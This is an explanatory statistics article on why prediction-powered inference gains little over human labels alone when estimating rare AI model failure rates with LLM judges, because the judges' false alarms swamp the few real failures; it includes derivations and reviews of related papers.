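# Why prediction-powered estimates gain little when model failures are rare and judges miss them

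## Estimating a failure rate from few human labels and many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates an average from a small set of trusted measurements and a much larger set of machine predictions. Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced it in 2023. Researchers have since proposed it for disease prevalence, satellite surveys and social science, and for testing language models, where the average is often a failure rate.

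A model's failure rate (θ) is the share of its outputs, on a stated distribution of inputs, that a human expert would call failures. The definition includes the distribution because the same chatbot may fail on one in ten thousand ordinary customer questions but on one in ten deliberate attacks.

Measuring θ takes people who can recognise a failure, and their time is expensive. The usual way to save money is to use a judge, an automated grader (normally itself a language model) that reads an output and either flags it as a failure or passes it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluation with a judge among the natural uses of PPI, because human ratings of factuality or toxicity are expensive, while model ratings are cheap but can't be treated as ground truth.

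When failures are rare and serious, people deciding whether to release a system usually need an upper limit on its failure rate, given the evidence. Even a rate of one in a thousand means a thousand failures a day for a system that handles a million requests a day. The rate could still be high even if a test finds no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) reviewed published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a major vascular injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes similar regulatory requirements for drug developers to provide an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in the trials.

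### What human labels show on their own

Let Y be 1 for an output that the expert calls a failure and 0 for an acceptable one, and let θ be the true failure rate. With n labelled outputs drawn at random, the human-only estimate is the average of the Y's, and its variance is θ(1−θ)/n. The standard error, which is the square root of that variance, measures the typical size of the estimate's error. With n = 1,000, it is 0.013 at θ = 0.2, a small fraction of the rate, but 0.001 at θ = 0.001, as large as the rate itself. The size of the standard error relative to the rate depends mainly on the expected number of failures in the sample, nθ, which is 200 in the first case and 1 in the second.

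The exact binomial bound turns a count of failures into an upper limit. If experts find x failures among n outputs, the bound is the rate U at which a sample of that size would contain x or fewer failures only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}U^k(1-U)^{n-k}=0.05$$

Any higher rate would make a count this low even less likely. When x = 0, the sum has only one term, (1−U)ⁿ, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, U is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Eypasch credits its simple form to the statistician Hanley. For 1,000 labels, the bound is 0.0030 after no failures, 0.0047 after one and 0.0063 after two.

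This is the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, with the whole 5% risk of error placed on one side. The two-sided version puts 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n when no failures are observed.

Comparing such procedures requires knowing their coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value over repeated samples. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) confirms that the coverage of the Clopper–Pearson interval never drops below the stated level, at any sample size. It also calls the interval "wastefully conservative". At a low rate such as θ = 0.001, with n = 1,000, the lowest upper bound the procedure can return is 0.0030. This is above the true rate, so a nominal 95% bound covers it 100% of the time. Practitioners still use the interval widely. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial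 proportion* (2013) attributes its appeal to avoiding the risk of coverage below the stated level, which seems a fair reason to accept a conservative bound for a safety claim.

The common alternative is the normal interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. It is justified by the central limit theorem: averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve more closely as the sample grows. Textbooks often recommend using it only when the expected count is at least 5 or 10, but Brown and colleagues show that it isn't safe even then. Standard PPI uses normal intervals.

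### Adding the judge

A judge can miss a true failure (a false negative) or flag an acceptable output (a false positive, or false alarm). Recall (r), also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of true failures that the judge flags. The false alarm rate (f), or false positive rate, is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures.

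Take a model that fails 20% of the time and a judge with r = 0.6 and f = 0.01. Experts label 1,000 outputs, the judge labels the same 1,000, and the counts come out like this:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: failure | 126 | 84 (missed failures) | 210 |
| Human: acceptable | 8 (false alarms) | 782 | 790 |
| Total | 134 | 866 | 1,000 |

The judge's precision in this sample is 126/134, or 94%. The judge also labels another million outputs and flags 12.8% of them. That flag rate is far below the true failure rate because the judge misses two in five failures.

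PPI starts from the judge's flag rate and adds a correction, the rectifier, which is the average of human label minus judge label over the outputs that have both. With F for the judge's label (1 for a flag, 0 for a pass), n human-labelled outputs and N others:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j}_{\text{flag rate}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i)}_{\text{rectifier}}$$

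Each missed failure adds 1 to the rectifier's sum, each false alarm subtracts 1, and each case where the judge and the human agree adds 0. In the example, the rectifier is (84 − 8)/1,000 = 0.076, so the PPI estimate is 0.128 + 0.076 = 0.204, compared with 0.210 from the human labels alone.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples, whatever the judge is like. The proof takes two lines:

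$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}]=\mathbb{E}[F]+\mathbb{E}[Y-F]$$
$$=\mathbb{E}[F]+\mathbb{E}[Y]-\mathbb{E}[F]=\mathbb{E}[Y]=\theta$$

Nothing here depends on the judge's skill. A judge that flipped coins would pass the same test.

Song and colleagues set out two conditions that do matter. The human-labelled outputs must come from the same distribution as the rest, which random selection ensures, and the judge must be independent of the labels in the rectifier. If a developer trains the judge on those 1,000 outputs, its errors there will look smaller than they are elsewhere, and the interval will be too narrow. The same presumably happens if someone tunes the judge's prompt on them.

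PPI equals the human-only estimate plus the difference between the judge's flag rate on the million outputs and its flag rate on the thousand: 0.210 + (0.128 − 0.134) = 0.204. By chance, the human sample contained ten failures too many. The judge's flag rate was also high in that sample, so PPI moves the estimate back towards the truth. PPI can correct only for chance error that also shifts the judge's flag rate. If the extra ten failures had all been ones the judge misses, its flag rate on the sample would have been normal and PPI would have corrected nothing.

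The sample multiplier measures the gain as the number of human labels a human-only estimate would need to reach the same variance, divided by the number actually used. A multiplier of 2 means that 1,000 human labels plus a judge give the same variance as 2,000 human labels alone. The multiplier can fall below 1, since a poor judge can give the rectifier a larger variance than the human labels have. PPI therefore originally promised only that its intervals would be valid in large samples whatever the quality of the predictions, and narrower than human-only intervals if the predictions were good.

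### PPI++ and the claim that it always helps

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, set out to remove the risk of doing worse. They multiply the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_{\lambda}=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar F_{N}-\bar F_{n})$$

Here Ȳ is the average of the human labels, F̄ with subscript N is the judge's flag rate on the outputs that only the judge has labelled, and F̄ with subscript n is its flag rate on the human-labelled ones. At λ = 0 the result is the human-only estimate and at λ = 1 it is PPI. For any fixed λ it stays unbiased, because the bracket averages zero. The weight with the lowest variance is

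$$\lambda^{*}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,F)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

which is large when flags and failures go together and zero when they are unrelated. Nobody knows the covariance in advance, so PPI++ estimates it from the human-labelled outputs. The authors' software package, ppi_py, estimates the weight by default. In the 20% example the estimated λ is 0.88 and the PPI++ estimate is 0.205.

The paper's abstract promises confidence sets "that always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", meaning intervals based on human labels alone. The theorem behind this promise compares variances in the limit as n grows, and the body of the paper says that PPI++ "(asymptotically) dominates" classical inference. In the simulations for an average, the tuned method is also essentially never worse than either alternative, but Angelopoulos and colleagues drew the outcomes from a normal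 distribution. Large-sample arguments work about as well as they can on such data, and far less well on a thousand labels with a single 1 among them.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the claim that PPI++ always improves on the human-only estimate. PPI++ uses the same few human labels to estimate the failure rate and to decide how far to trust the judge, and errors in the second task make the first less accurate. For normally distributed data, the paper finds that PPI++ beats the human-only estimate only if the correlation between human and judge labels exceeds 1/√(n−2), where n is the number of human labels. It also shows that the usual variance formula for PPI++ gives a smaller value than the human-only formula in every sample, even in settings where PPI++ has the larger true error. The PPI++ intervals are therefore always narrower, but they may not contain the true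 failure rate often enough.

### A failure rate of one in a thousand

Suppose the failure rate is now θ = 0.001 and the judge's recall is still r = 0.6. Experts label n = 1,000 outputs and the judge labels N = 1,000,000. The judge's false alarm rate is either f = 0, meaning it never flags an acceptable output, or f = 0.01, as in the example above.

The million outputs include about 1,000 failures. The judge flags about 600 of them and misses the other 400. With f = 0.01, it also flags about 9,990 outputs that are not failures, so it flags 1.06% of all outputs when only 0.1% are failures. The human sample contains one failure on average, and 37% of such samples contain none.

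At n = 1,000, the bell-curve threshold of Mani and colleagues is a correlation of 0.03. Both judges exceed it, with correlations of 0.77 for f = 0 and 0.18 for f = 0.01, which might suggest that 1,000 labels are plenty.

Even for the judge that never raises a false alarm, the estimated λ can be far from the best value, which is 1. The variance of this judge's flags is about 0.0006, so the estimated λ is roughly the share of the human-labeled sample that the judge correctly flagged, divided by 0.0006. One flagged failure gives λ ≈ 1.7 and two give λ ≈ 3.3. If the sample contains two flagged failures and no missed ones, the human-only estimate is 0.002. PPI++ then subtracts 3.3 × (0.002 − 0.0006) from that and gets −0.0027, a negative failure rate. About one sample in eight contains two or more flagged failures.

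These samples lower the average estimate. Mani and colleagues give an exact formula for the bias of PPI++ when it uses all the labels for both tasks and the judge's overall flag rate is known. A million judge labels almost meet the second condition. For the running example with f = 0, the formula gives a bias of −0.001. The model's true failure rate is one in a thousand, so the average PPI++ estimate is approximately zero. Its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) is about five times that of the estimate from human labels alone.

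An obvious fix is to restrict λ to between 0 and 1, which Angelopoulos and colleagues consider for other problems but regard as unnecessary for averages. Here it reduces the mean squared error to about 60% of the human-only figure, though the average estimate is still 0.00067, a third too low. The shortfall comes from the 55% of samples in which the judge flags nothing. In those samples the estimated λ is zero, so PPI++ discards a million judge labels because the thousand human labels provide no evidence that the judge is any good.

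## One judge at three failure rates

At a failure rate of one in a thousand, the PPI++ weight λ is hard to estimate from a thousand human labels. Even if the developer knew the best λ in advance, the judge's benefit would be limited by how well its flags track real failures, which depends on how often the model fails. With a judge that has recall r = 0.6 and false alarm rate f = 0.01, each human label is worth about two labels without the judge when the model fails 20% of the time, about 1.28 when it fails 1% of the time, and 1.03 when it fails 0.1% of the time.

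A false alarm rate of 1% is not a pessimistic assumption. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated evaluators in production at the education company MagicSchool. Once real failures became rare, false positives were the main problem, and a rate "as low as 1%" was enough to swamp the real failures and overwhelm the analysts who reviewed the flags. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, measured much higher rates for two OpenAI models that judged which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. When people preferred the second answer, the judges chose the first in 26% to 56% of cases. Taste is harder to predict than a clear failure, so those figures are weak evidence about a safety judge, but they don't suggest that 1% is easy to achieve.

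### The variance of the rectifier

Let D = Y − F be the difference that the rectifier averages. It can take three values:

| What happens | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misses a failure | +1 | θ(1−r) |
| The judge raises a false alarm | −1 | (1−θ)f |
| Human and judge agree | 0 | the rest |

The mean of D is the first probability minus the second:

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\theta(1-r)-(1-\theta)f$$

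Squaring D turns both kinds of error into 1, so the mean of D² is simply the judge's total error rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2]=\theta(1-r)+(1-\theta)f$$

The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=\theta(1-r)+(1-\theta)f-\left[\theta(1-r)-(1-\theta)f\right]^2$$

At low failure rates, the squared bracket is tiny, so the variance is close to the share of outputs the judge gets wrong.

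The flag rate comes from a separate sample, so its variance simply adds to the rectifier's. Writing p = θr + (1−θ)f for the flag rate,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}})=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{n}$$

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove the same formula in other symbols. They write q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity (the share of 0s that the judge labels 0), with m human labels and n outputs that only the judge has labelled. Their second term is

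$$\frac{(1-\theta)(1-q_0)+\theta(1-q_1)-(\theta-p)^2}{m}$$

Setting q₁ = r and q₀ = 1 − f gives the result above, because θ − p is the mean of D. Their paper estimates a success rate, such as the share of comparisons that a chatbot wins, while θ here is a failure rate. This doesn't change the result, because using 1 for an acceptable output only swaps missed failures and false alarms in the formula, and their sum stays the same.

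The formula is exact at every sample size. At θ = 0.001, the judge with f = 0.01 will on average catch 0.6 failures, miss 0.4 and raise 10 false alarms among 1,000 human-labelled outputs. The number of false alarms varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 3. Dividing by 1,000 gives an error of about 0.003 in the estimate, which is three times the failure rate.

Suppose the experts find one failure and the judge flags it too. The human-only estimate is 0.001, which happens to be the true rate. If the judge also raises 7 false alarms in the sample, the rectifier is −0.007, and PPI adds it to a flag rate of 0.0106 to get 0.0036. With 13 false alarms, PPI gives −0.0024. Neither count is unusual, and plain PPI gives a negative estimate in more than a third of all samples.

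### When plain PPI loses to human labels alone

With N very large, the first term of the PPI variance disappears, and PPI beats the human-only estimate only if Var(D) is below θ(1−θ). When failures and false alarms are both rare, the squares drop out of both sides and the condition becomes

$$\theta(1-r)+f<\theta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f<\theta r$$

The human-only estimate varies because the number of failures in the sample varies. PPI removes the variation from failures that the judge catches, which make up θr of all outputs, but adds variation from false alarms, which make up about f. It removes more than it adds if more than half of the judge's flags are correct. If the judge's precision is below one half, plain PPI is worse than the human-only estimate.

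For r = 0.6, the exact break-even false alarm rate is 10% when the model fails 20% of the time (the approximation gives 12%), 0.6% when it fails 1% of the time, and 0.06% when it fails 0.1% of the time. The judge in the running example has a false alarm rate of 1%, which is below the limit at the 20% failure rate but about 17 times the limit at 0.1%. This judge stops helping plain PPI once the model's failure rate drops below about 1.7%.

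Improving a model therefore makes the same judge less useful. Even if its recall and false alarm rate stay the same, the judge can go from halving the variance to multiplying it by ten.

### The best that PPI++ can do

PPI++ can avoid that loss by turning the judge down. For a fixed weight λ, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}+\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(F)\left(\frac1n+\frac1N\right)-\frac{2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,F)}{n}$$

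This is a quadratic in λ. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the λ at its minimum, and putting that value back in leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,F)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. With N much larger than n, the fraction N/(n+N) is close to 1, and dividing the human-only variance by this one gives the sample multiplier:

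$$\text{multiplier}\approx\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the same result as a rule of thumb for planning a study, that predictions reduce the number of human labels needed by a share of about ρ². A ρ² of 0.5 halves the labelling, and 0.9 cuts it by 90%. For yes-or-no labels, no method that is unbiased in large samples can save more labelling with the same flags.

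Chen, Lu and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no labels and large N, the best weight λ* equals the failure rate among flagged outputs minus the failure rate among passed ones. The first rate is the judge's precision, and the second is nearly zero when failures are rare, so λ* is roughly the precision. Plain PPI always uses λ = 1, as if every flag were correct.

### Recall times precision

Few developers know the correlation between their judge and their experts, but many have some idea of the judge's recall and precision. The covariance of Y and F is θ(r − p), and a little algebra turns ρ² into

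$$\rho^2=r\times\text{precision}\times\frac{(1-p/r)^2}{(1-\theta)(1-p)}$$

When failures and flags are both rare, the last factor is close to 1, and ρ² is close to recall times precision.

Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves that if the number of outputs that both human and judge pass grows without bound while the other three counts stay fixed, the correlation tends to the square root of precision times recall. The proof divides the top and bottom of the correlation formula by the growing count, so the small fractions go to zero. Crall also gives a computer-checked version in the proof language Lean. Ecologists had already noticed the same limit when measuring how often two species occur together. They did not want a comparison of two meadow flowers to change because someone had added survey sites in swamps and cities, where neither species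 grows.

Crall's limit assumes a fixed number of false alarms. A judge with a fixed false alarm rate raises more false alarms as the number of acceptable outputs grows, so the last factor in the formula stays below 1. For r = 0.6 and f = 0.01, it settles at about 0.98, which is close enough to 1.

Failures that the judge misses account for a share 1 − r of the human-only variance, and the judge's labels can't reduce that part. Failures that it catches account for the remaining share r. PPI++ can remove a fraction of that share equal to the judge's precision, the proportion of its flags that are correct, so the total reduction is the product of r and precision. With r = 0.6 and a precision of 5.7%, PPI++ removes 5.7% of 60%, or about 3.4% of the variance.

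Precision itself depends on the failure rate. At low rates it is about θr/(θr + f), so

$$\rho^2\approx\frac{\theta r^2}{\theta r+f}$$

When false alarms far outnumber caught failures, ρ² is close to θr²/f, so it falls about tenfold when the failure rate falls tenfold. For a model that fails once in 10,000 outputs, combining the running example's judge with 1,000 human labels would give the same precision as using fewer than 1,004 human labels alone.

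### The three rates side by side

The first three columns of numbers below use the same judge (r = 0.6, f = 0.01) and change only the model's failure rate. The last column removes the false alarms. All multipliers assume that N is very large and, for PPI++, that the developer knows the best λ.

| | θ = 20% | θ = 1% | θ = 0.1% | θ = 0.1%, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures per 1,000 outputs | 80 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
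| False alarms per 1,000 outputs | 8 | 9.9 | 10 | 0 |
| Share of outputs where judge and human agree | 91.2% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.96% |
| Precision | 94% | 38% | 5.7% | 100% |
| Variance of Y | 0.160 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Variance of Y − F | 0.083 | 0.0139 | 0.0103 | 0.0004 |
| Recall × precision | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.034 | 0.60 |
| ρ² | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.033 | 0.60 |
| Best λ | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
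| Multiplier, plain PPI | 1.93 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| Multiplier, PPI++ | 2.00 | 1.28 | 1.03 | 2.50 |

The two variance rows explain the collapse. When the failure rate drops from 20% to 0.1%, the variance of a human label falls by a factor of 160. The variance of the rectifier falls by a factor of only 8, because false alarms remain at about 1% of all outputs. PPI is meant to replace the human label with a quantity that has lower variance, but at a failure rate of 0.1% the rectifier's variance is ten times higher.

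PPI++ avoids the damage by setting λ to 0.06, which gives the judge almost no weight. The resulting multiplier is 1.03. A developer who pays experts for 1,000 labels and runs the judge on a million further outputs gets about the same precision as one who pays for 1,034 labels and doesn't use the judge.

As failures become rarer, the judge's agreement with the human experts rises from 91% to 99%, even though the judge becomes less useful. At the lowest failure rate, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the experts on 99.9% of outputs but would not improve the estimate.

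These figures come from a formula, but Chen, Guo and Li found much the same with real data. They used 33,126 skin images, 1.8% of which showed melanoma, and asked how many pathology-confirmed labels a study would need to detect a change of one percentage point in that share. It would need 1,334 labels without predictions, and 1,296 with their best model's predictions on 10,000 unlabelled images. Saving 38 labels implies a ρ² of about 0.03, nearly the same as in the running example, where the prevalence is one-eighteenth as high.

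The melanoma models had some skill by the usual measure, which is how often a model ranks an image with melanoma above one without. The best model did so 83% of the time and the weakest 72%. Yet PPI needed 1,299 labels with the weakest model, fewer than the 1,310 it needed with another model that scored 79%. This measure doesn't depend on how rare the disease is, so it is a poor guide to how many labels PPI will save. The models also produced probabilities, which carry more information than a yes-or-no flag, but this made little difference.

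### False alarms first, then misses

At a failure rate of 0.1% (θ = 0.001), raising the judge's recall to 100% without changing its false alarm rate increases the PPI++ multiplier from 1.03 to 1.10. Removing the false alarms without changing recall increases it to 2.5. In the next table, the false alarm rate falls in steps while recall stays at 60% and the failure rate at 0.1%.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million outputs | Precision | Plain PPI | PPI++ |
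|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,990 | 6% | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 38% | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| 0.0006 | 599 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 0.0004 | 400 | 60% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 86% | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Cutting false alarms tenfold would be a considerable improvement for most judges, but it raises the multiplier only to 1.29. Missed failures become the larger part of the rectifier's variance only when the false-alarm rate f falls below θ(1−r). At a failure rate of 0.1%, that threshold is 0.0004, or one false alarm in 2,500 acceptable outputs. At a failure rate of 20%, it is about 8%. The judge's false-alarm rate is well below that, so misses make up 91% of its errors, compared with 4% when the failure rate is 0.1%.

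If the judge raises no false alarms, the rectifier consists only of missed failures. Its variance is about θ(1−r), compared with θ for the human labels, so the multiplier is 1/(1−r). That is 2.5 for a recall of 0.6, 10 for 0.9, and 100 for 0.99. In large samples, misses therefore limit the gain but don't eliminate it. A judge that catches 60% of failures and raises no false alarms would be well worth using, provided the human sample is big enough for the variance to summarize the error fairly. A sample of a thousand labels that contains 0.4 missed failures on average may be too small.

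False alarms cause most of the harm, so accepting lower recall to avoid them can help. MagicSchool's engineers used panels of judges for their critical cases and stopped at the first judge that passed an output, so the panel flagged only what every judge had flagged. If a developer did this with two judges like the one in the running example, and their errors were independent, recall would fall to 0.36 and the false alarm rate to 0.0001. The PPI++ multiplier would rise from 1.03 to 1.39. A third judge would lower it to 1.27, because few false alarms would remain and each extra judge would mostly make the panel miss more real failures.

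Assuming independence is generous, because language models probably misjudge many of the same outputs. If so, a second judge would remove fewer false alarms than this and also lose fewer failures. The MagicSchool team kept a pool of egregious failures to check that its evaluators still caught severe cases after they were made to flag less. Anyone who tightens a judge to improve PPI would need a similar check, because the judge's remaining recall limits how much PPI can help.

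### A rule of thumb for ρ²

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends aiming for a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below about 0.2 not worth using. These thresholds come from simulations with 1,000 judge-scored items across several kinds of data and statistical test. At a ρ² of 0.4, adding the judge was equivalent to having 1.57 times as many human labels on average, and 1.36 times as many in the least favourable setting. At 0.2, the least favourable setting gave 1.06 times as many. With unlimited judge labels, the formula gives 1.67 for a ρ² of 0.4 and 1.25 for 0.2.

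By this standard, the running example's judge is good enough at a failure rate of 20% (ρ² = 0.50), marginal at 1% (0.22) and far too weak at 0.1% (0.033). Its ρ² exceeds 0.4 only when the model fails more than about 3.6% of the time, and falls below 0.2 at a failure rate of about 0.9%. For ρ² to reach 0.4 at a failure rate of 0.1% with the same recall, the judge's false alarms would have to fall from 100 to 3 in every 10,000 acceptable outputs.

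Arawjo also translates the thresholds into Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. A ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and 0.2 to about 0.43. The judge's kappa at the three failure rates is 0.68, 0.46 and 0.10, so the verdicts are the same as with ρ². Relying on raw agreement, which ranges from 91% to 99%, would have led to the wrong verdict.

The advice is sound for the multiplier, but one step is risky when failures are rare. To choose ρ² before labelling begins, Arawjo suggests using the value from an earlier validation of a similar judge or trying a range of plausible values. Developers often validate judges on collections with plenty of failures, because recall is hard to measure with almost none. On a set in which half the outputs are failures, the running example's judge has a ρ² of 0.41 and just passes. With the same recall and false alarm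 rate, it has a ρ² of 0.033 on the outputs the developer wants to know about. Recall and the false alarm rate may carry over between collections if the failures in both are of similar kinds, but the correlation changes with the failure rate and has to be recalculated for the rate the developer expects.

ρ² can't always be measured afterwards from the human-labelled outputs, because the correlation is undefined when a sample contains no failure, as happens in 37% of the running example's samples. The multipliers above also leave out the precision lost by estimating λ, which Mani and colleagues identified. When the true multiplier is only 1.03, even a small loss could cancel the gain.

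### More judge labels do not help

Judge labels are cheap, but collecting more of them adds little once there are about ten for every human label. In the variance formula for PPI++, the number of judge labels, N, appears only in the fraction N/(n+N), which is already 0.91 at that ratio and can never exceed 1. In simulations with 50 human labels, Chen, Guo and Li saw the gains rise quickly at first and then level off at around 10 to 20 judge labels per human label. The running example already has 1,000 per human label, so more would add almost nothing.

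With 1,000 human labels and f = 0.01, increasing the number of judge labels from 10,000 to a million raises the PPI++ multiplier from 1.031 to 1.034, about the same gain as adding three human labels. For the judge without false alarms, the same increase raises the multiplier from 2.20 to 2.49, but even a billion judge labels would add almost nothing more.

Lee and Kim (2026) explain this in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* by splitting the variance of plain PPI into two parts. The first is the variance that would remain if experts had labelled every output, and it shrinks as N grows. The second comes from the differences between human and judge labels, which can be measured only on the human-labelled outputs. With few human labels, the second part dominates unless the judge is highly accurate. In the running example with f = 0.01, it is about 10,000 times as large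 as the first, and about 400 times as large even without false alarms.

More predictions would help in some studies. Chen, Guo and Li also planned a study to compare the shares of two common types of pancreas cell, using predictions based on the activity of a single gene. These predictions were nearly perfect, with a ρ² of 0.97. By the rule of thumb, an unlimited supply of unlabelled cells would have cut the number of expert labels needed from 785 to about two dozen. With only 500 unlabelled cells, the study still needed 325. For a rare failure and a judge with a 1% false alarm rate, the limit is instead the number of human labels and how many of them are failures.

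## Frontier models graded by other models

The judge in the running example is made up. A judge with far fewer false alarms would be worth many more human labels, so it matters how accurate a judge has to be and how accurate existing judges are.

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) studied the case where a newly released model may be better than any model available to grade it. The setup is the same as for PPI, except that 1 stands for a success and 0 for a failure. Three numbers describe it completely: how often the model succeeds (1−θ in the notation used so far), how often the judge is right about successes (1−f), and how often the judge is right about failures (r).

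### The best any unbiased method can do

The paper's first main theorem is that no unbiased estimator built from these labels has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight λ*. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result that gives the minimum variance of any unbiased estimate based on the information in the data. Dorner and colleagues calculated how much information both kinds of label carry about the three unknown numbers. The resulting minimum variance for the success rate equals the PPI++ variance.

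The reason is easier to see when N is so large that the judge's flag rate p is known. Let a be the failure rate among flagged outputs (the precision) and c the failure rate among passed ones. Then

$$\theta=p\,a+(1-p)\,c$$

The million judge labels reveal p, but only human labels carry information about a and c. About np of the human-labelled outputs are flagged and n(1−p) are passed, so the remaining variance is approximately

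$$\frac{p\,a(1-a)+(1-p)\,c(1-c)}{n}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

In the running example with f = 0.01, the two terms in the numerator are 0.00057 and 0.00040. Their sum is 0.00097, compared with 0.00100 for human labels alone. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about which flags are correct, and collecting more flags would not resolve that.

The theorem covers random samples and methods that treat the judge as a black box, using its verdicts but not the content of the prompts. A method that chooses which outputs the experts label could do better, as could a biased method such as PPI++ with λ restricted to between 0 and 1. Ordinary PPI++ can fall short of the best performance the theorem allows because it has to estimate λ*.

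### Why the multiplier stops at two

The second theorem applies to a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 1/2, so the sample multiplier is at most 2.

Dorner and colleagues prove this by checking every point where ρ² could reach its maximum. For a judge that does better than chance, there is a shorter argument. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model succeeds, it makes at least as many errors as the model:

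$$\theta(1-r)+(1-\theta)f\ge\theta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad(1-\theta)f\ge\theta r$$

The second inequality means that false alarms are at least as common as caught failures, so precision is at most one half. Since ρ² is recall times precision times a factor that can't exceed 1 here, it is also at most one half. (The factor is the last one in the earlier formula for ρ². It stays below 1 because p/r is at least p and, at this precision, at least 2θ.)

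A judge can escape the limit only if it agrees with the experts on more than 80% of outputs when the model fails 20% of the time, more than 99% when the model fails 1% of the time, and more than 99.9% when the model fails 0.1% of the time. The judge in the running example agrees on 91%, 98.6% and 99.0% of outputs at these failure rates, so it meets only the first requirement. At the lowest failure rate, it makes about ten errors for every failure of the model.

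This is nearly the break-even condition for plain PPI, f < θr. At a failure rate of 0.1% and a recall of 0.6, both conditions require a false alarm rate below about 0.06%. The conditions differ when failures are common. At a failure rate of 20% and the same recall, the limit of two doesn't apply if the judge's false alarm rate is below 15%, but plain PPI does worse than human labels alone if that rate is above 10%.

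A model that fails once in a thousand outputs sets the bar for its judge at 99.9% agreement, however capable the judge is, so the difficulty is not confined to weak judges grading stronger models. Dorner and colleagues accept that their limit need not hold where grading an output is much easier than producing a good one. Recognising a dangerous answer may well be easier than never giving one, but the judge must still meet that bar.

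The gain grows only gradually as the judge's error rate falls below the model's failure rate. If the judge errs ε times as often as the model fails, with ε no greater than 1, the paper proves that the multiplier on human labels is at most 2/ε. When failures are rare and the judge only flags or passes, the limit is tighter, about 1 + 1/ε. At a failure rate of 0.1%, making 1,000 human labels worth 10,000 would therefore require a judge that errs at most one-ninth as often as the model fails, which means about 99.99% agreement with the human labels.

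Human experts may not agree with each other even 99.9% of the time. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that consult documents before answering, compared a Claude Opus 4.7 judge with two human annotators on 100 examples. The judge agreed with one annotator on 96% and the other on 95%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 97%. Verdicts were split roughly evenly, so these examples were harder to judge than ordinary traffic, where most outputs are plainly acceptable. But 100 examples are far too few to establish 99.9% agreement. By the rule of three, that would take about 3,000 human-labelled outputs with no disagreements, three times as many as the running example has.

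### Exam questions and chatbot contests

Dorner and colleagues also measured the correlation between true and judged scores on public benchmarks and used it to calculate the best possible multiplier. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they took models' answers from a public leaderboard and produced the judged scores by replacing the answer key with a judge model's answers. The judge therefore marks an answer wrong whenever it would have chosen a different one. The judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

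The multiplier was below 2, and often well below, for every model except Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than the judges. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B, a case where the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

On MT-Bench, experts had compared pairs of chatbot responses to the same prompt. Dorner and colleagues treated the experts' majority vote as the truth, used GPT-4's choices as the judge's labels and dropped the ties. The multiplier came close to 2 for some of the six chatbots but did not exceed it for any. On TruthfulQA, a third question-answering benchmark, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested graded the weakest.

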